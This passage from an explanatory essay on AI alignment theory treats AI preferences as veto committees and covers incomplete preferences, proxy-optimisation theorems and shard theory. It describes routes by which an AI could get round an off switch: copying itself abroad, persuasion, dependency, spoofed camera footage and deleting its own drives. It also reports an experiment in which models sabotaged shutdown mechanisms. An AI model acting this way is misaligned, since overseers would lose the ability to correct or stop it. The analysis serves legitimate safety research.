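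The pizza contract fits their conclusion. If David's score counts twice, anchovy and pepperoni each total 7 and mushroom totals 4. The contract never ends with mushroom, so no other policy has a higher total. The pair now behave like one maximiser who cares twice as much about David's tastes as about John's. More generally, if members judge policies by their average scores and can toss coins, any policy that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement maximises some weighted total of those scores.

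### Where the contract could fail

John and David behave inconsistently in this story. When they trade, they judge each swap by the pizza it gives them now, but when they write the contract, they think about the whole game. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is strange and suggest that the planning might come from elsewhere, either from a designer or from a training process that shapes an agent which never looks ahead itself.

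Alternatively, the members could always look ahead and value a pizza partly for what they can exchange it for. If plenty of vegetarians want to swap sausage, the members' favourite, for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth having. But its value falls as time runs out, or if there turn out to be few vegetarians. A fixed ranking of toppings would soon be out of date, so a contract would have to set a policy for different circumstances instead.

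Different beliefs can also prevent a deal. Suppose John thinks one offer in ten will be pepperoni, while David thinks nine in ten will be. John expects to accept a lot of anchovy and see little pepperoni in return. David expects to lose the anchovy almost every time and to gain little from John's promise. No pair of probabilities would make both of them expect to benefit. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people who disagree about the future can bet on it, which might make a deal possible. Subagents that shared one set of beliefs would not have this problem.

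Even members who agree about the future can fail to agree on terms. John and David both benefit from any contract in which David gives way with a probability between 37.5% and 75%. John would like 75% and David 37.5%, and if each holds out for his preferred figure, they may sign nothing. A planner that could read both members' scores and choose for them would avoid this failure, as it would the other bargaining failures described earlier.

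Members might also dislike the bargaining itself. If John and David each lose more than 0.125 by negotiating, no contract leaves both of them better off. A river standard might object to letting a coin decide what happens to the river, whatever the odds. Wentworth and Lorell count only final states, so their argument leaves out such objections.

The contract also depends on being able to leave the middle state. If they could never trade away an anchovy pizza, David would have nothing to give John in return. Many real changes, such as draining a wetland, are similarly hard to reverse. Vetoes on irreversible changes are therefore more likely to survive. But an AI that handles many projects could still trade a concession on one for a concession on another.

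The contract's benefit is also odd because it exists only in the overall probabilities. In every row of the table, the contract leads either to the same pizza as the vetoes or to one that the pair cannot rank against that pizza, so they never get a pizza that both prefer to the one they would otherwise have had.

Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends Stochastic Dominance, which conflicts with another principle, Statewise Maximality, in cases like this. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes, so John and David should sign. Statewise Maximality allows an agent to keep a gamble that is certain not to result in an outcome it disprefers, so they may refuse. An AI whose members vote on average scores, like the water AI, would sign in any case.

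### Thornley's reply

Thornley, whose proposal for making AI accept shutdown depends on preferential gaps, replied that the argument covers only one way of making decisions. Wentworth and Lorell's agent refuses any swap that a member dislikes, without considering what might follow. An agent with the same gaps could look ahead instead. If it has mushroom pizza and knows that swapping it for anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it can make both swaps. It gets the better pizza without a contract or any change to its preferences.

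An agent that looks ahead can collect the gain without filling its gaps, while a short-sighted agent never finds out what it missed and so has no reason to change. The argument for filling the gaps still works when a far-sighted designer shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that case but points out that people are the designers and could choose to leave the gaps in.

Developers may fill gaps in an AI's preferences without meaning to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that the data used to align AI usually comes from people who had to choose between two options and could not answer that the two were incomparable. An AI trained on such data may learn a ranking that those people never had. The paper describes this as a basic flaw in current methods and proposes dropping the assumption that preferences are complete.

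Wentworth replied to Thornley that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Suppose an agent with mushroom thinks there is a 50% chance that taking anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni. Thornley would treat taking anchovy as a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. If the agent cannot rank that gamble against mushroom, keeping mushroom is not a mistake.

Keeping it leaves the agent worse off if the pepperoni offer comes and no better off, in any way it can rank, if the offer does not come. A critic could still call that foolish, but a general rule against such choices would make preferences circular. If the agent cannot rank two options, X and Y, the rule would place X above a coin toss between a slightly worse X and a slightly better Y, and that toss above Y. It would also place Y above a toss between a slightly worse Y and a slightly better X, and that second toss above X.

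### What the coherence theorems prove

Thornley has also disputed the broader idea that capable agents must, as a matter of mathematics, be maximisers. Writers on AI risk have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they usually cite and argued that none of them proves this.

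John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, one of the kind Bales discusses, assumes complete preferences and contains nothing about dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem is similar. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they do so because their beliefs are flawed, not their preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it also assumes complete preferences.

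So anyone who wants to show that capable agents will have complete preferences needs a separate argument. The usual one is a money pump like Mandler's, in which an agent makes two swaps, each between options it cannot rank, and ends up worse off. Thornley notes that the agent's preferences never require it to make both swaps. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

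This policy never makes a far-sighted agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X earlier and can now choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. This goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then Z is also worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X. The proof assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming and that its strict preferences are transitive.

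Thornley's critics reply that many theorems bear on how coherent agents behave, even if none settles the matter alone, and that it is reasonable to expect a capable system to have complete preferences. They and Thornley disagree partly about what people meant by "coherence theorems". The case against gaps in a veto committee's preferences rests on assumptions about how an agent chooses, and those assumptions could be false.

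### A rule that keeps the gaps

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this kind of policy into a general rule. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent using Strong Maximality rules out any option it considers worse than another, then any option it considers exactly as good as one already ruled out. It may choose any option that remains.

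Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to whole plans. At each point, a plan is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

- It passes Bradley's test against the other plans that are still available.
- No other plan that passes the test now had a stronger claim at an earlier point.

The second condition only breaks ties, so the rule never tells the agent to choose something it likes less.

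Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap the mushroom for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. It can plan to keep the mushroom, stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. The agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so it rules out keeping the mushroom. It may follow either of the other plans.

Now suppose the agent has pepperoni, and can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for mushroom. The agent rules out mushroom at the start, so if it takes the anchovy, it will refuse the mushroom, even though it would have had no preference between the two if they had been its only options.

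Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan worse than another it could have followed. When outcomes are certain, the proof requires only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The result extends to uncertainty if the agent's preferences remain stable. It covers agents that work backwards from the end of a decision problem. It also covers agents that make a new plan at every step, provided the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

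Incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Petersen's rule in support of this, and adds that many decision theorists do not consider completeness a requirement of rationality. They ask only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning someone could fill the gaps without contradicting the existing preferences.

### Whether the gaps close in practice

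An agent might keep the gaps in its preferences but end up acting as though it had filled them, which Petersen calls trammelling. The pizza example gives a reason to worry about this, because a later offer settles a choice that the agent's preferences left open. The agent has mushroom and no preference between mushroom and anchovy, but if it knows that it can later trade anchovy for pepperoni, it has to give up the mushroom.

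Petersen argues that agents which know what lies ahead are not trammelled in any way that matters. He gives the example of a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which one it will reach. But this does not mean the mule prefers that one, because both were acceptable when it set off.

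In the comments on the post, Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves like a maximiser that prefers it. If the water AI had settled on a dam, the city would care whether it kept building and care little how many other plans it had once found acceptable. Petersen replied that a maximiser that really preferred the dam would choose it every time, whereas an agent with a gap might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

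Petersen also studied agents that have not thought of some of the options they will meet. If later choices involve no new options, the agent remains as free as it was. If new options appear, some gaps can close, because the agent now has to avoid anything worse than what it could have had before. But Petersen proved that when the options fall into classes, with the agent able to rank everything within a class and nothing between classes, the choice among the best options from each class always stays open. With the three toppings, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy another, so the agent can always choose freely between pepperoni and anchovy.

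However, this limit does not cover most veto committees, because the proof assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. The water AI cannot rank the dam against today's network, but it would rank a plan that scored +5 by every standard above both, so these three options cannot be sorted into the classes the proof needs. A weaker result still applies when the agent cannot rank any two of the options in front of it and no other option beats any of them. In that case, its choice stays open.

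### How strong the pressure is

Whether a real AI would fill the gaps in its preferences depends on how much it loses by keeping them. Bales doubts that advanced AI would go to great lengths to avoid exploitation. To run a money pump, an exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences and own the things it offered to trade. Someone in that position could also use fraud or threats, which work just as well on an AI with perfectly consistent preferences. Developers could put the effort that goes into consistency into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Working out the best action by the full theory also takes an impossible amount of computing when the AI represents the world in fine detail.

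Some of these points are weaker against the argument from missed gains. An AI loses money to a money pump only if circumstances or another agent offer it the right series of trades. John and David lose their 0.125 through ordinary offers, without anyone trying to cheat them. A large organisation that let an AI manage thousands of decisions would meet such offers all the time, and a competitor whose AI accepted them would gradually get ahead. The size of this advantage is unknown in general, but in the pizza case it is between 5% and 7% of each member's score.

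Bales also considers an AI that trains its own successor. If the AI has circular preferences, any successor with consistent ones will sometimes pay for a swap that the AI considers worse. The AI may therefore prefer a successor that shares its inconsistency. Similarly, an AI with vetoes could reject a successor that ranked the dam above today's network, because the dam would be worse by the AI's river standard.

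But a gap in an agent's preferences provides no such defence by itself. Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to protect these gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y will usually resist a change that would make it prefer Y, because it would then choose what it now likes less. If it has no preference between them, gaining a preference would never lead it to choose anything it now likes less, so it may let the change happen. Thornley has considered training agents to value their current pattern of preferences but does not want to rely on that training.

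Bales predicts that competition and development will push AI closer to expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations it is likely to meet. Like the pressure to finish tasks, this would first remove the vetoes that get in the way every day. An AI might keep a ban on damming rivers only until it had dozens of dams to consider.

### Gaps without vetoes

If Petersen and Thornley are right, a capable agent can keep its preferential gaps. But it might still lose its inertia, because their rules let it choose freely between options it cannot rank.

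In the water example, neither the dam nor the pipe repairs is better by every standard, so under Dynamic Strong Maximality the AI may choose either. If the dam is the only plan available, the AI may build it or leave things alone. A committee with vetoes would refuse the dam in both cases.

Suppose the AI considers ten separate projects like the dam and decides each one by tossing a coin. The chance that it leaves the river alone every time is 1 in 1,024. Its preferences would still be incomplete after the tenth project, but this incompleteness would not protect the river.

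Whether Petersen or Wentworth is right about trammelling matters little here, because the river standard cannot stop the dam in either case. If Petersen is right, the AI may build the dam despite having no preference for it. If Wentworth is right, the AI may pick the dam and then act as if it preferred it.

An AI could still combine gaps with caution. Whenever it found several plans acceptable, it could choose one that was at least as good as the present by every standard. In the water example, it would repair the pipes. As long as one of the acceptable plans met this condition, the AI would lose nothing by its own standards, and neither Petersen's rule nor Thornley's would give it a reason to drop the habit. But neither rule gives it a reason to adopt the habit, so it would have to come from training or from a designer, and there is only weak evidence that training produces anything like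 it.

### Vetoes over whole policies

The cautious habit amounts to moving the veto from single steps to whole policies. A policy specifies what the AI does in every situation it might meet. Each member vetoes any policy under which it expects to do worse than if things were left as they are.

This avoids Wentworth and Lorell's objection. If John and David have mushroom and know they can reach pepperoni through anchovy, they consider the whole route and both approve it. They no longer miss gains because a single step looks bad.

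But the contract is also a policy, and John and David both expect to gain 0.125 from it, so neither uses his policy-level veto to block it. Adopting it ends the step-level vetoes. John can then no longer block a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the pair behave like the maximiser that counts David's score twice.

The same thing can happen with a city's water. Suppose the AI is considering three projects. Each raises the scores for two standards by 2 and lowers the score for the third by 1, and the standard that loses is different for each project.

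| Project | Cost | Drought | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment plant | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Cheaper pumps | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| River barrier | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| All three | +3 | +3 | +3 |

If vetoes apply to each step, the AI refuses all three projects and the city stays as it is, whereas if they apply to the policy as a whole, it carries out all three. The river is still better off overall in the second case, even though the AI has built a barrier across it.

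Vetoes over whole policies would rarely lead to deadlock. A policy for the next thousand decisions has far more adjustable parts than an AI is likely to have standards. If the decisions affect those standards in different ways, Wendel's theorem implies that some policy will almost certainly satisfy every standard.

The AI still won't adopt a policy that it expects to be worse than the status quo by any of its standards, so it cannot simply sacrifice the river to the other two standards. But as with single gambles, this protection applies only on average, and it depends on the accuracy of the AI's forecasts. How much each standard gains in exchange for its veto also depends on the terms of the bargain, which matters a great deal if only one of the AI's standards reflects what people value.

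A designer could try to keep the step-level vetoes by forbidding the members from making contracts. The AI would then have to leave its decision-making unchanged, even when every member wants to change it, and it would keep passing up options that are better by all its standards. An AI capable enough to see those options might also look for arrangements that work like contracts but don't count as contracts, such as handing the work to another system that has no vetoes.

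### Deleting a drive instead of bargaining with it

Bargaining would partly satisfy each of an AI's drives, but an AI that could modify itself might instead remove the drive that was in the way. People try to do this too. Someone who wants to stop eating junk food will usually stop buying it and hope the craving fades, rather than allow themselves a little. An AI that could edit its own training data would have more effective ways to remove a drive.

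Deleting a drive may satisfy the other drives better than compromising with it. Adding wetlands and summer water releases made the dam acceptable under the river standard, but lowered the cost score by 1 and the drought score by 1.5. Without the river standard, the AI could build the original dam and avoid both losses.

A river standard that could veto any plan would block its own removal. But as discussed under shard theory, a learned drive may respond only to situations that activate it. A plan to remove the standard by taking conflicting examples out of a training file might not activate it, since nothing in the plan mentions water. The standard would then have no influence over that plan, even if it had an absolute veto over dams.

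Some supporters of shard theory expect a gentler outcome. They agree that drives which interfere with one another will probably settle into something close to a single utility function. But they think the choice of function would depend on the existing drives, which would block any function that the AI could foresee having terrible results. For example, a drive to care for dogs would block a function that led to a future without them. This depends on each drive having enough influence to affect the decision and on the AI predicting the results correctly. Competition could also push an AI to become more consistent before it had worked out what it would lose.

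Developers might try to train an AI to want to keep all its drives, but this is harder than training it to care about rivers. They can see roughly what an AI is dealing with when it works on a river survey, and reward it accordingly. To reward the right thoughts about which of its own drives to keep, they would first need tools that could read those thoughts reliably.

Bales is unsure whether advanced AI would modify itself to become more consistent. Even if it would not, developers who reward it for finishing tasks may train away any drive that repeatedly stops it from finishing them. A concern for people's welfare could easily be one of those drives.

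## What a veto does when an AI shares only some human values

An AI that kept its vetoes might still share only some human values. How well the vetoes protected people would then depend on which values it shared and whether the members holding those values could recognise a bad plan.

Suppose an AI works like a committee with two members. Member H has human values, and member P has alien values that training produced by accident. The AI can leave the world as it is, release a cure for a common disease, or replace humanity with something P likes better.

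| Option | Value to H | Value to P | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release the cure | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Replace humanity | −100 | 300 | 20 |

A maximiser with these weights replaces humanity, even though it gives human values more than twice the weight of P's. A veto committee releases the cure instead, because both members gain from it and H vetoes replacing humanity.

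The maximiser would choose the cure if H's weight were 0.75. But if replacing humanity were worth 3,000 to P instead of 300, H's weight would have to be about 0.97. The usual worry about partial value agreement is that nothing limits how much an outcome can be worth to P. If a capable AI searches widely enough, it may find an option that scores so highly on its alien values that the human ones make no difference.

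### What a maximiser does to a missing value

Sometimes an AI entirely lacks a value that people hold. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a mind could share nearly every human value and still create a future worth almost nothing. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued people's feelings but not what the feelings are about might fill the world with the feeling of having helped a friend, even though no friends existed. Yudkowsky thinks there are several values whose individual loss would be this bad, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

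Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. Trying new things is useful only up to a point, so most maximisers would explore until they had found the best option they were likely to find, and then repeat it. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

These thought experiments show that such minds are conceivable, but not how likely training is to produce one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes a more general argument, using a mathematical model in which people care about *L* attributes of the world. More of each is always better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The AI's score depends on only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is less than *L*.

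Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the AI could still raise the score by giving up a little of that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the score includes. The optimisation would therefore not yet have settled.

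Their example is a system that chooses what people see on a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of a state is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers put only those two in the score. Suppose each attribute starts at 4 and cannot fall below zero.

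| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Score maximised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

At first the system can improve things for everyone by using idle resources. After that, it can raise its score only by taking from diversity and well-being, and it eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start.

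It need not have ended lower, since the first result doesn't compare the final state with the starting one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions for a much worse result. Whatever level of human utility anyone names, optimising any fixed, incomplete score will eventually bring utility down to that level or below, if two things are true:

- For every level of utility, the set of states that resources allow and that people value at least that highly is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.
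- At least one attribute missing from the score can fall low enough.

The compactness condition holds, for instance, if the attributes contribute to utility separately and the benefit each gives for the resources it uses keeps shrinking toward zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete score.

### How far the theorem reaches

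In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth finds two faults with these conditions. First, the missing attributes may not be able to fall very far. In Neth's example, only happiness and beauty matter, and an AI maximises happiness alone. If both start at 2, the AI ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total rises slightly from 4. If both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although optimisation can go just as wrong when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

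Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the score is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Together with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result, this implies that an AI which optimises to the end will leave the world worse than it is today. Human survival seems to meet the condition easily, since people exist today and, by H's standards, no gain elsewhere would make up for their disappearance.

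The condition requires only some ordering of states from worse to better, possibly with gaps, rather than a precise measure of human utility. That makes it easier to apply to people whose own values conflict.

However, all these results describe only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, and an AI that stopped early could do a great deal of good. The results also assume that the AI can trade any attribute for any other, but a chess program that considers only legal moves will not take resources from the rest of the world, however well it plays.

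*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mentions the theorem among several works on limiting how hard an AI optimises. A veto committee is one possible limit, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing values.

### A committee can spend them too

Suppose the website's designers replace the score with a veto committee that has one member for revenue and one for engagement. If the system trades a little well-being for more revenue, neither member objects, because the change is a Pareto improvement for this committee.

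The proof of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result therefore also works for committees. As long as diversity or well-being is above zero, the committee can take some of it to raise revenue without lowering engagement, or the reverse. The committee deadlocks only when both missing attributes reach zero. If revenue and engagement share the gains equally, the result is the same 14.1 that the maximiser reached. The only difference is that a committee might get there more slowly if it waited for other people to suggest changes instead of looking for them itself.

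Adding a member for well-being would keep well-being at 4 or above, but diversity would still fall to zero.

Having many goals doesn't make an AI safe. Even if an AI acted like a committee of a thousand members, each with an alien goal and a veto, its members could all agree to replace people if none of them valued people. The AI could divide the land, energy and materials that people use among all thousand goals, so every member could gain and have no reason to veto the plan.

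Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a remedy close to a complete set of vetoes, in which the AI may change the attributes in its score but must leave all the others unchanged. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, and in the website example the system would stop at 19.7. They expect this to be difficult because the list of things the AI must leave alone is long and nobody knows everything on it, so designers could not give every value a veto.

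### When one member is right about everything

A member like H would cover the values that designers forget. Suppose H holds every human value and never misjudges a plan. If outcomes are certain and the committee votes on one change at a time, people will never be worse off, by H's score, than they are today.

The guarantee weakens if the members can make contracts, which they have reason to do whenever both expect to gain. Suppose they can agree on a lottery that leads to replacement with probability *p* and to the cure otherwise. Their expected scores are:

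H: 5 − 105*p*

P: 1 + 299*p*

H expects to do at least as well as today if *p* is no more than 5/105, or 1 in 21. P wants *p* to be as high as possible. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to predict or choose a fair bargain, picks the lottery that gives the highest product of the two members' gains:

(5 − 105*p*) × (1 + 299*p*)

This is highest when *p* is about 2.2%. H then expects 2.7 and P expects 7.6, so both do better on average than they do today. But H, whose values and judgement are perfect, has agreed to a 1 in 45 chance that the AI replaces humanity. If the AI made 31 bargains on these terms, the chance that at least one ended in replacement would be about 50%.

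P gets this bargain only if it can hold the cure back. If the committee just voted on the cure, it would release it, because P gains 1 from it. H would then have 5, which is more than any lottery between the cure and replacement can offer it. P therefore needs a credible threat to veto the cure unless H accepts some risk. P would lose only 1 by carrying out the threat, while H would lose 5. If the AI released the cure before bargaining began, H would refuse every such lottery until P had something else to withhold.

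The size of H's scores also matters once lotteries are allowed. When outcomes are certain, H vetoes replacement whether it scores −1 or −100, because both scores rank it below today. In a lottery, the score determines how much risk of replacement H accepts. With a score of −100, H treats replacing humanity as only 20 times as bad as the cure is good. If the score were −1,490 or lower, the Nash solution would contain no chance of replacement. A member that ranked every outcome correctly could therefore still accept far too much risk.

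Designers could avoid this by having H vote on each possible result of a plan instead of the average result. H would then veto any plan that might end in replacement. But almost any plan, including the release of a new medicine, has a tiny chance of ending in disaster, so H would veto the cure too. To get anything done, the designers would have to let H ignore very small risks, which add up over many decisions.

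### When many members are each partly right

Training might split an AI's human values among different members. One could care about health, another about freedom and a third about variety. Each would be right about one part of human life but take no account of the rest.

Suppose a plan would keep everyone in excellent hospitals for life. It scores +100 for health, −60 for freedom and −30 for variety. A maximiser that adds these scores gets +10 and carries out the plan. A committee whose members each judge one value and can veto the plan rejects it, because the members for freedom and variety object. The vetoes help here even though no member understands human values as a whole.

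If training left out the variety member, the committee could also approve a plan in which everyone chooses their favourite day and then relives it for ever. The health member would approve because the day contains no illness, and the freedom member would approve because each person chose the day. This is Yudkowsky's first example, and vetoes would not prevent it.

Adding members can fill such gaps. If ten human values are essential and training gives each member a 90% chance of learning each one, a single member will have all ten only 35% of the time. With three members whose omissions are independent, there is a 99% chance that every value has at least one defender.

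The members are probably not independent, though, because they come from the same training. A value that rarely appears in the training data could be missing from all three. Neth makes a similar point about giving an AI several scores and requiring it to do well on all of them. This can help, but the scores can still leave out something important if nobody can measure it.

Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, would like AI to form its values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms human values, so that it also picks up values nobody thought to list. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope compares two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more precisely than a painter could, but a painted copy also reproduces some of the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, without anyone having to ask for them. Similarly,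 the AI might be less exact on the values that people can specify, but it would match the others at least in part.

If Pope is right, we can realistically aim for members that each share some human values, and giving each a veto would make good use of them. But a member can also veto a plan because of the values it gets wrong. If each of three members wrongly objects to a tenth of all good plans, and their mistakes are independent, the committee will block about 27% of good plans. Adding members makes it more likely that every value has a defender, but also that the committee blocks a good plan such as the cure.

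### Plans that the guard misjudges

So far, each member has judged plans correctly by its own standards. A real member would sometimes make mistakes, and a capable planner would find them.

Suppose there are many ways to replace humanity, each really worth −100 to H. H estimates the value of each, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25. H approves a plan only if the estimate is zero or higher, which takes an error of at least four standard deviations. This happens about once in 32,000 plans. But if the AI considers 100,000 plans and the errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that H approves at least one of them.

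The fast search for plans nobody objects to, which helps a committee out of deadlock, will turn up some plans that are good for everyone and others with faults that H cannot see. This can happen even if the planner is not trying to deceive H. For example, a plan might replace people so gradually that no single step looks like a loss.

The committee may also be more likely to choose the plans that H has misjudged. In Masatlioglu and Ok's account, a committee with several acceptable options picks the one with the highest total score. The cure totals 6, while a replacement plan that H mistakenly scores at zero totals 300, so the committee chooses the replacement plan. The more P gains from replacing people, the more the committee's choice depends on H never making a mistake.

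Alex Turner, who set out shard theory with Pope, thinks this picture misdescribes realistic agents because it assumes that one part of the AI invents plans without caring about people and another part checks them. He thinks an agent's values also influence which plans it considers. Someone who loves their children does not search through thousands of plans for one that would trick them into harming the children. So an AI's values would not have to withstand every plan a hostile search could find.

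In the example, if H steered the search away from replacement so well that the AI considered only 100 replacement plans, the chance that H approved one would fall to 0.3%. However, H would then be helping to decide which plans reach the committee, as well as vetoing them. Describing an AI as a veto committee doesn't specify whether its members can influence the search in this way.

Turner takes more seriously the related worry that how well an AI treats people might depend on many details of how its human values influence its decisions, and that training might have to get many of those details right. Turner considers this plausible and possibly very hard to solve.

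### A guard for the off switch

Specifying all human values is hard, so a designer might instead include a member that guards only the off switch, as a reader proposed in the comments on *Why Subagents?*.

The reader was responding to a known problem with making an AI unsure of what people want. Such an AI has a reason to accept correction while it is learning. But a powerful maximiser might learn faster by taking people's brains apart to see how they would have answered its questions. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason to let people correct it. A veto would not depend on the AI staying unsure.

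The new member, O, takes H's place on the committee. O has no preference about the cure, so the AI releases it. O vetoes replacing humanity because nobody would be left to use the switch, and it needs no information about health, freedom or boredom to do so.

A working switch would also let people fix other mistakes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete score can be safe if people keep changing it. They assume that the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. At each stage, people put the attributes that matter most at that moment into the score. As long as these attributes matter more than the others, every small step makes things better. If the AI also leaves everything outside the current score alone, and people choose the score well, the process leads to the best possible state. In the website example, that would be a total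 of 20. The process works only if the AI never interferes with people's ability to change the score.

Neth objects that people would have to measure how much every attribute matters, and that if they could, they would hardly need an incomplete score. Neth suggests a less ambitious approach, which also requires a working off switch, in which people watch whether things are getting better or worse overall and turn the AI off when they get worse.

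Somebody would still have to specify O, as the reply to the reader pointed out, and this is harder than it sounds. Cutting the wire clearly stops people from using the switch, but the AI could also persuade them never to press it. It could run a copy of itself in another country, so that pressing the switch achieved nothing. Or it could make hospitals so dependent on it that nobody dared to turn it off. Whoever specifies O would have to decide how it treats each of these cases.

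O would also have to care about the actual switch and actual people. If it judged plans by whether a camera showed people standing next to the switch, it would approve a plan to feed the camera old footage.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a formal mechanism similar to O's veto. The AI has lexicographic preferences that rank the shutdown instruction above every task. It prefers to shut down if the person says "shut down" and to stay on if the person says the opposite. The paper proves that this solves the shutdown problem within its model, but notes that such a preference is hard to learn from data on people's choices.

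The same paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on whether models would let people turn them off. The experimenters gave a model a series of tasks and warned it that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what users write. These models are no longer the latest, but their developers had trained them to follow instructions, and that training had not given them a reliable version of O.

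### Whether one aligned member is enough

Turner has defended the more general idea that having human values somewhere in an AI helps, even among many others. In an online discussion about whether theorists pay too much attention to maximisers, Turner argued that an AI with many influences on its decisions would be much easier to align than one with a single goal. Even if some part of the AI had to be perfect, perfecting one part would be easier than perfecting all of it. Other things being equal, the more interests are represented in the bargaining, the better the chance that some of them are aligned with people.

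Suppose each member of an AI has a 1% chance of holding human values, independently of the others. With 100 members, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If only one does, and the AI adds up its members' scores with equal weights, that member has a weight of 0.01. If the other 99 share P's values, replacing humanity outscores the cure by 296 to about 1. If each member has a veto instead, the one aligned member can block the replacement.

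Turner's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI with vetoes than for one that adds up scores. But shard theorists mostly expect bargaining. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the theory, describes shards that hold human values as "our representatives on the inside", which will negotiate for what people care about as the AI becomes more capable. It claims that even if these shards win only a small share of the AI's final values, a small share of everything the AI could reach in the universe would still be a lot. It also warns that capable shards will completely bypass smaller, simpler ones that get in their way. A shard that holds human values but cannot plan might therefore have no influence on the negotiations.

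A small share could be enough if sparing people lowers P's score very little. Suppose the AI finds a fourth option, in which people keep the Earth and P gets the rest of the universe. This is worth 2 to H and 290 to P. Even a maximiser now spares humanity if H's weight is above about 0.09, because P loses only 10 of its 300 points. With a weight of 0.01, the maximiser still replaces everyone.

A critic in the discussion with Turner objected that an outcome like this could itself be an existential catastrophe, because the universe would be worth far less than it might have been. A veto measured from the present would not prevent this, because it cannot protect something that people do not have yet. If the rest of the universe could one day have been worth 1,000 to people, H would still count the fourth option as a gain of 2, because H compares it with today. The committee would prefer that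 option to the cure, with a total of 292 against 6. How to choose the baseline is a separate problem.

The critic also asked what would happen if one member learned a distorted version of human values. Pursuing that version to the limit could be catastrophic, the critic said, and it was unclear what would correct the distortion before the AI's values became final. Even a member that cared about people might have to care in exactly the right way. Turner did not see why it would have to, and suspected that the critic was confusing the two worries described earlier: that an AI's values must withstand every plan, and that many details of those values must be right.

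A distorted member would do less harm in a veto committee than as the AI's only goal, because other members could block its worst ideas. But if it were the only member that cared about people, no other member would block the plans it wrongly approved. For example, if H cared about smiles instead of happiness, it would veto the replacement of humanity but might approve surgery that left everyone smiling permanently, and P would have no reason to object.

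The critic also worried that an AI that never settled on maximising anything might waste resources that could have done enormous good. The cure example shows how this could happen on a small scale. If the cure were worth −1 to P instead of 1, P would veto it, and the disease would go on killing people even though H was on the committee.

Finally, the critic warned that new approaches to alignment often look safer than old ones only because nobody has worked them out in enough detail to see how they would fail. Turner thanked the critic and was prepared for shard theory to run into such a failure one day. With a veto committee, it is at least clear how the members settle their conflicts. But nobody has yet shown how to train an AI so that a member with human values would have a veto rather than a small weight that the other members could outweigh.

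## What counts as the status quo, and how preserving it can do harm

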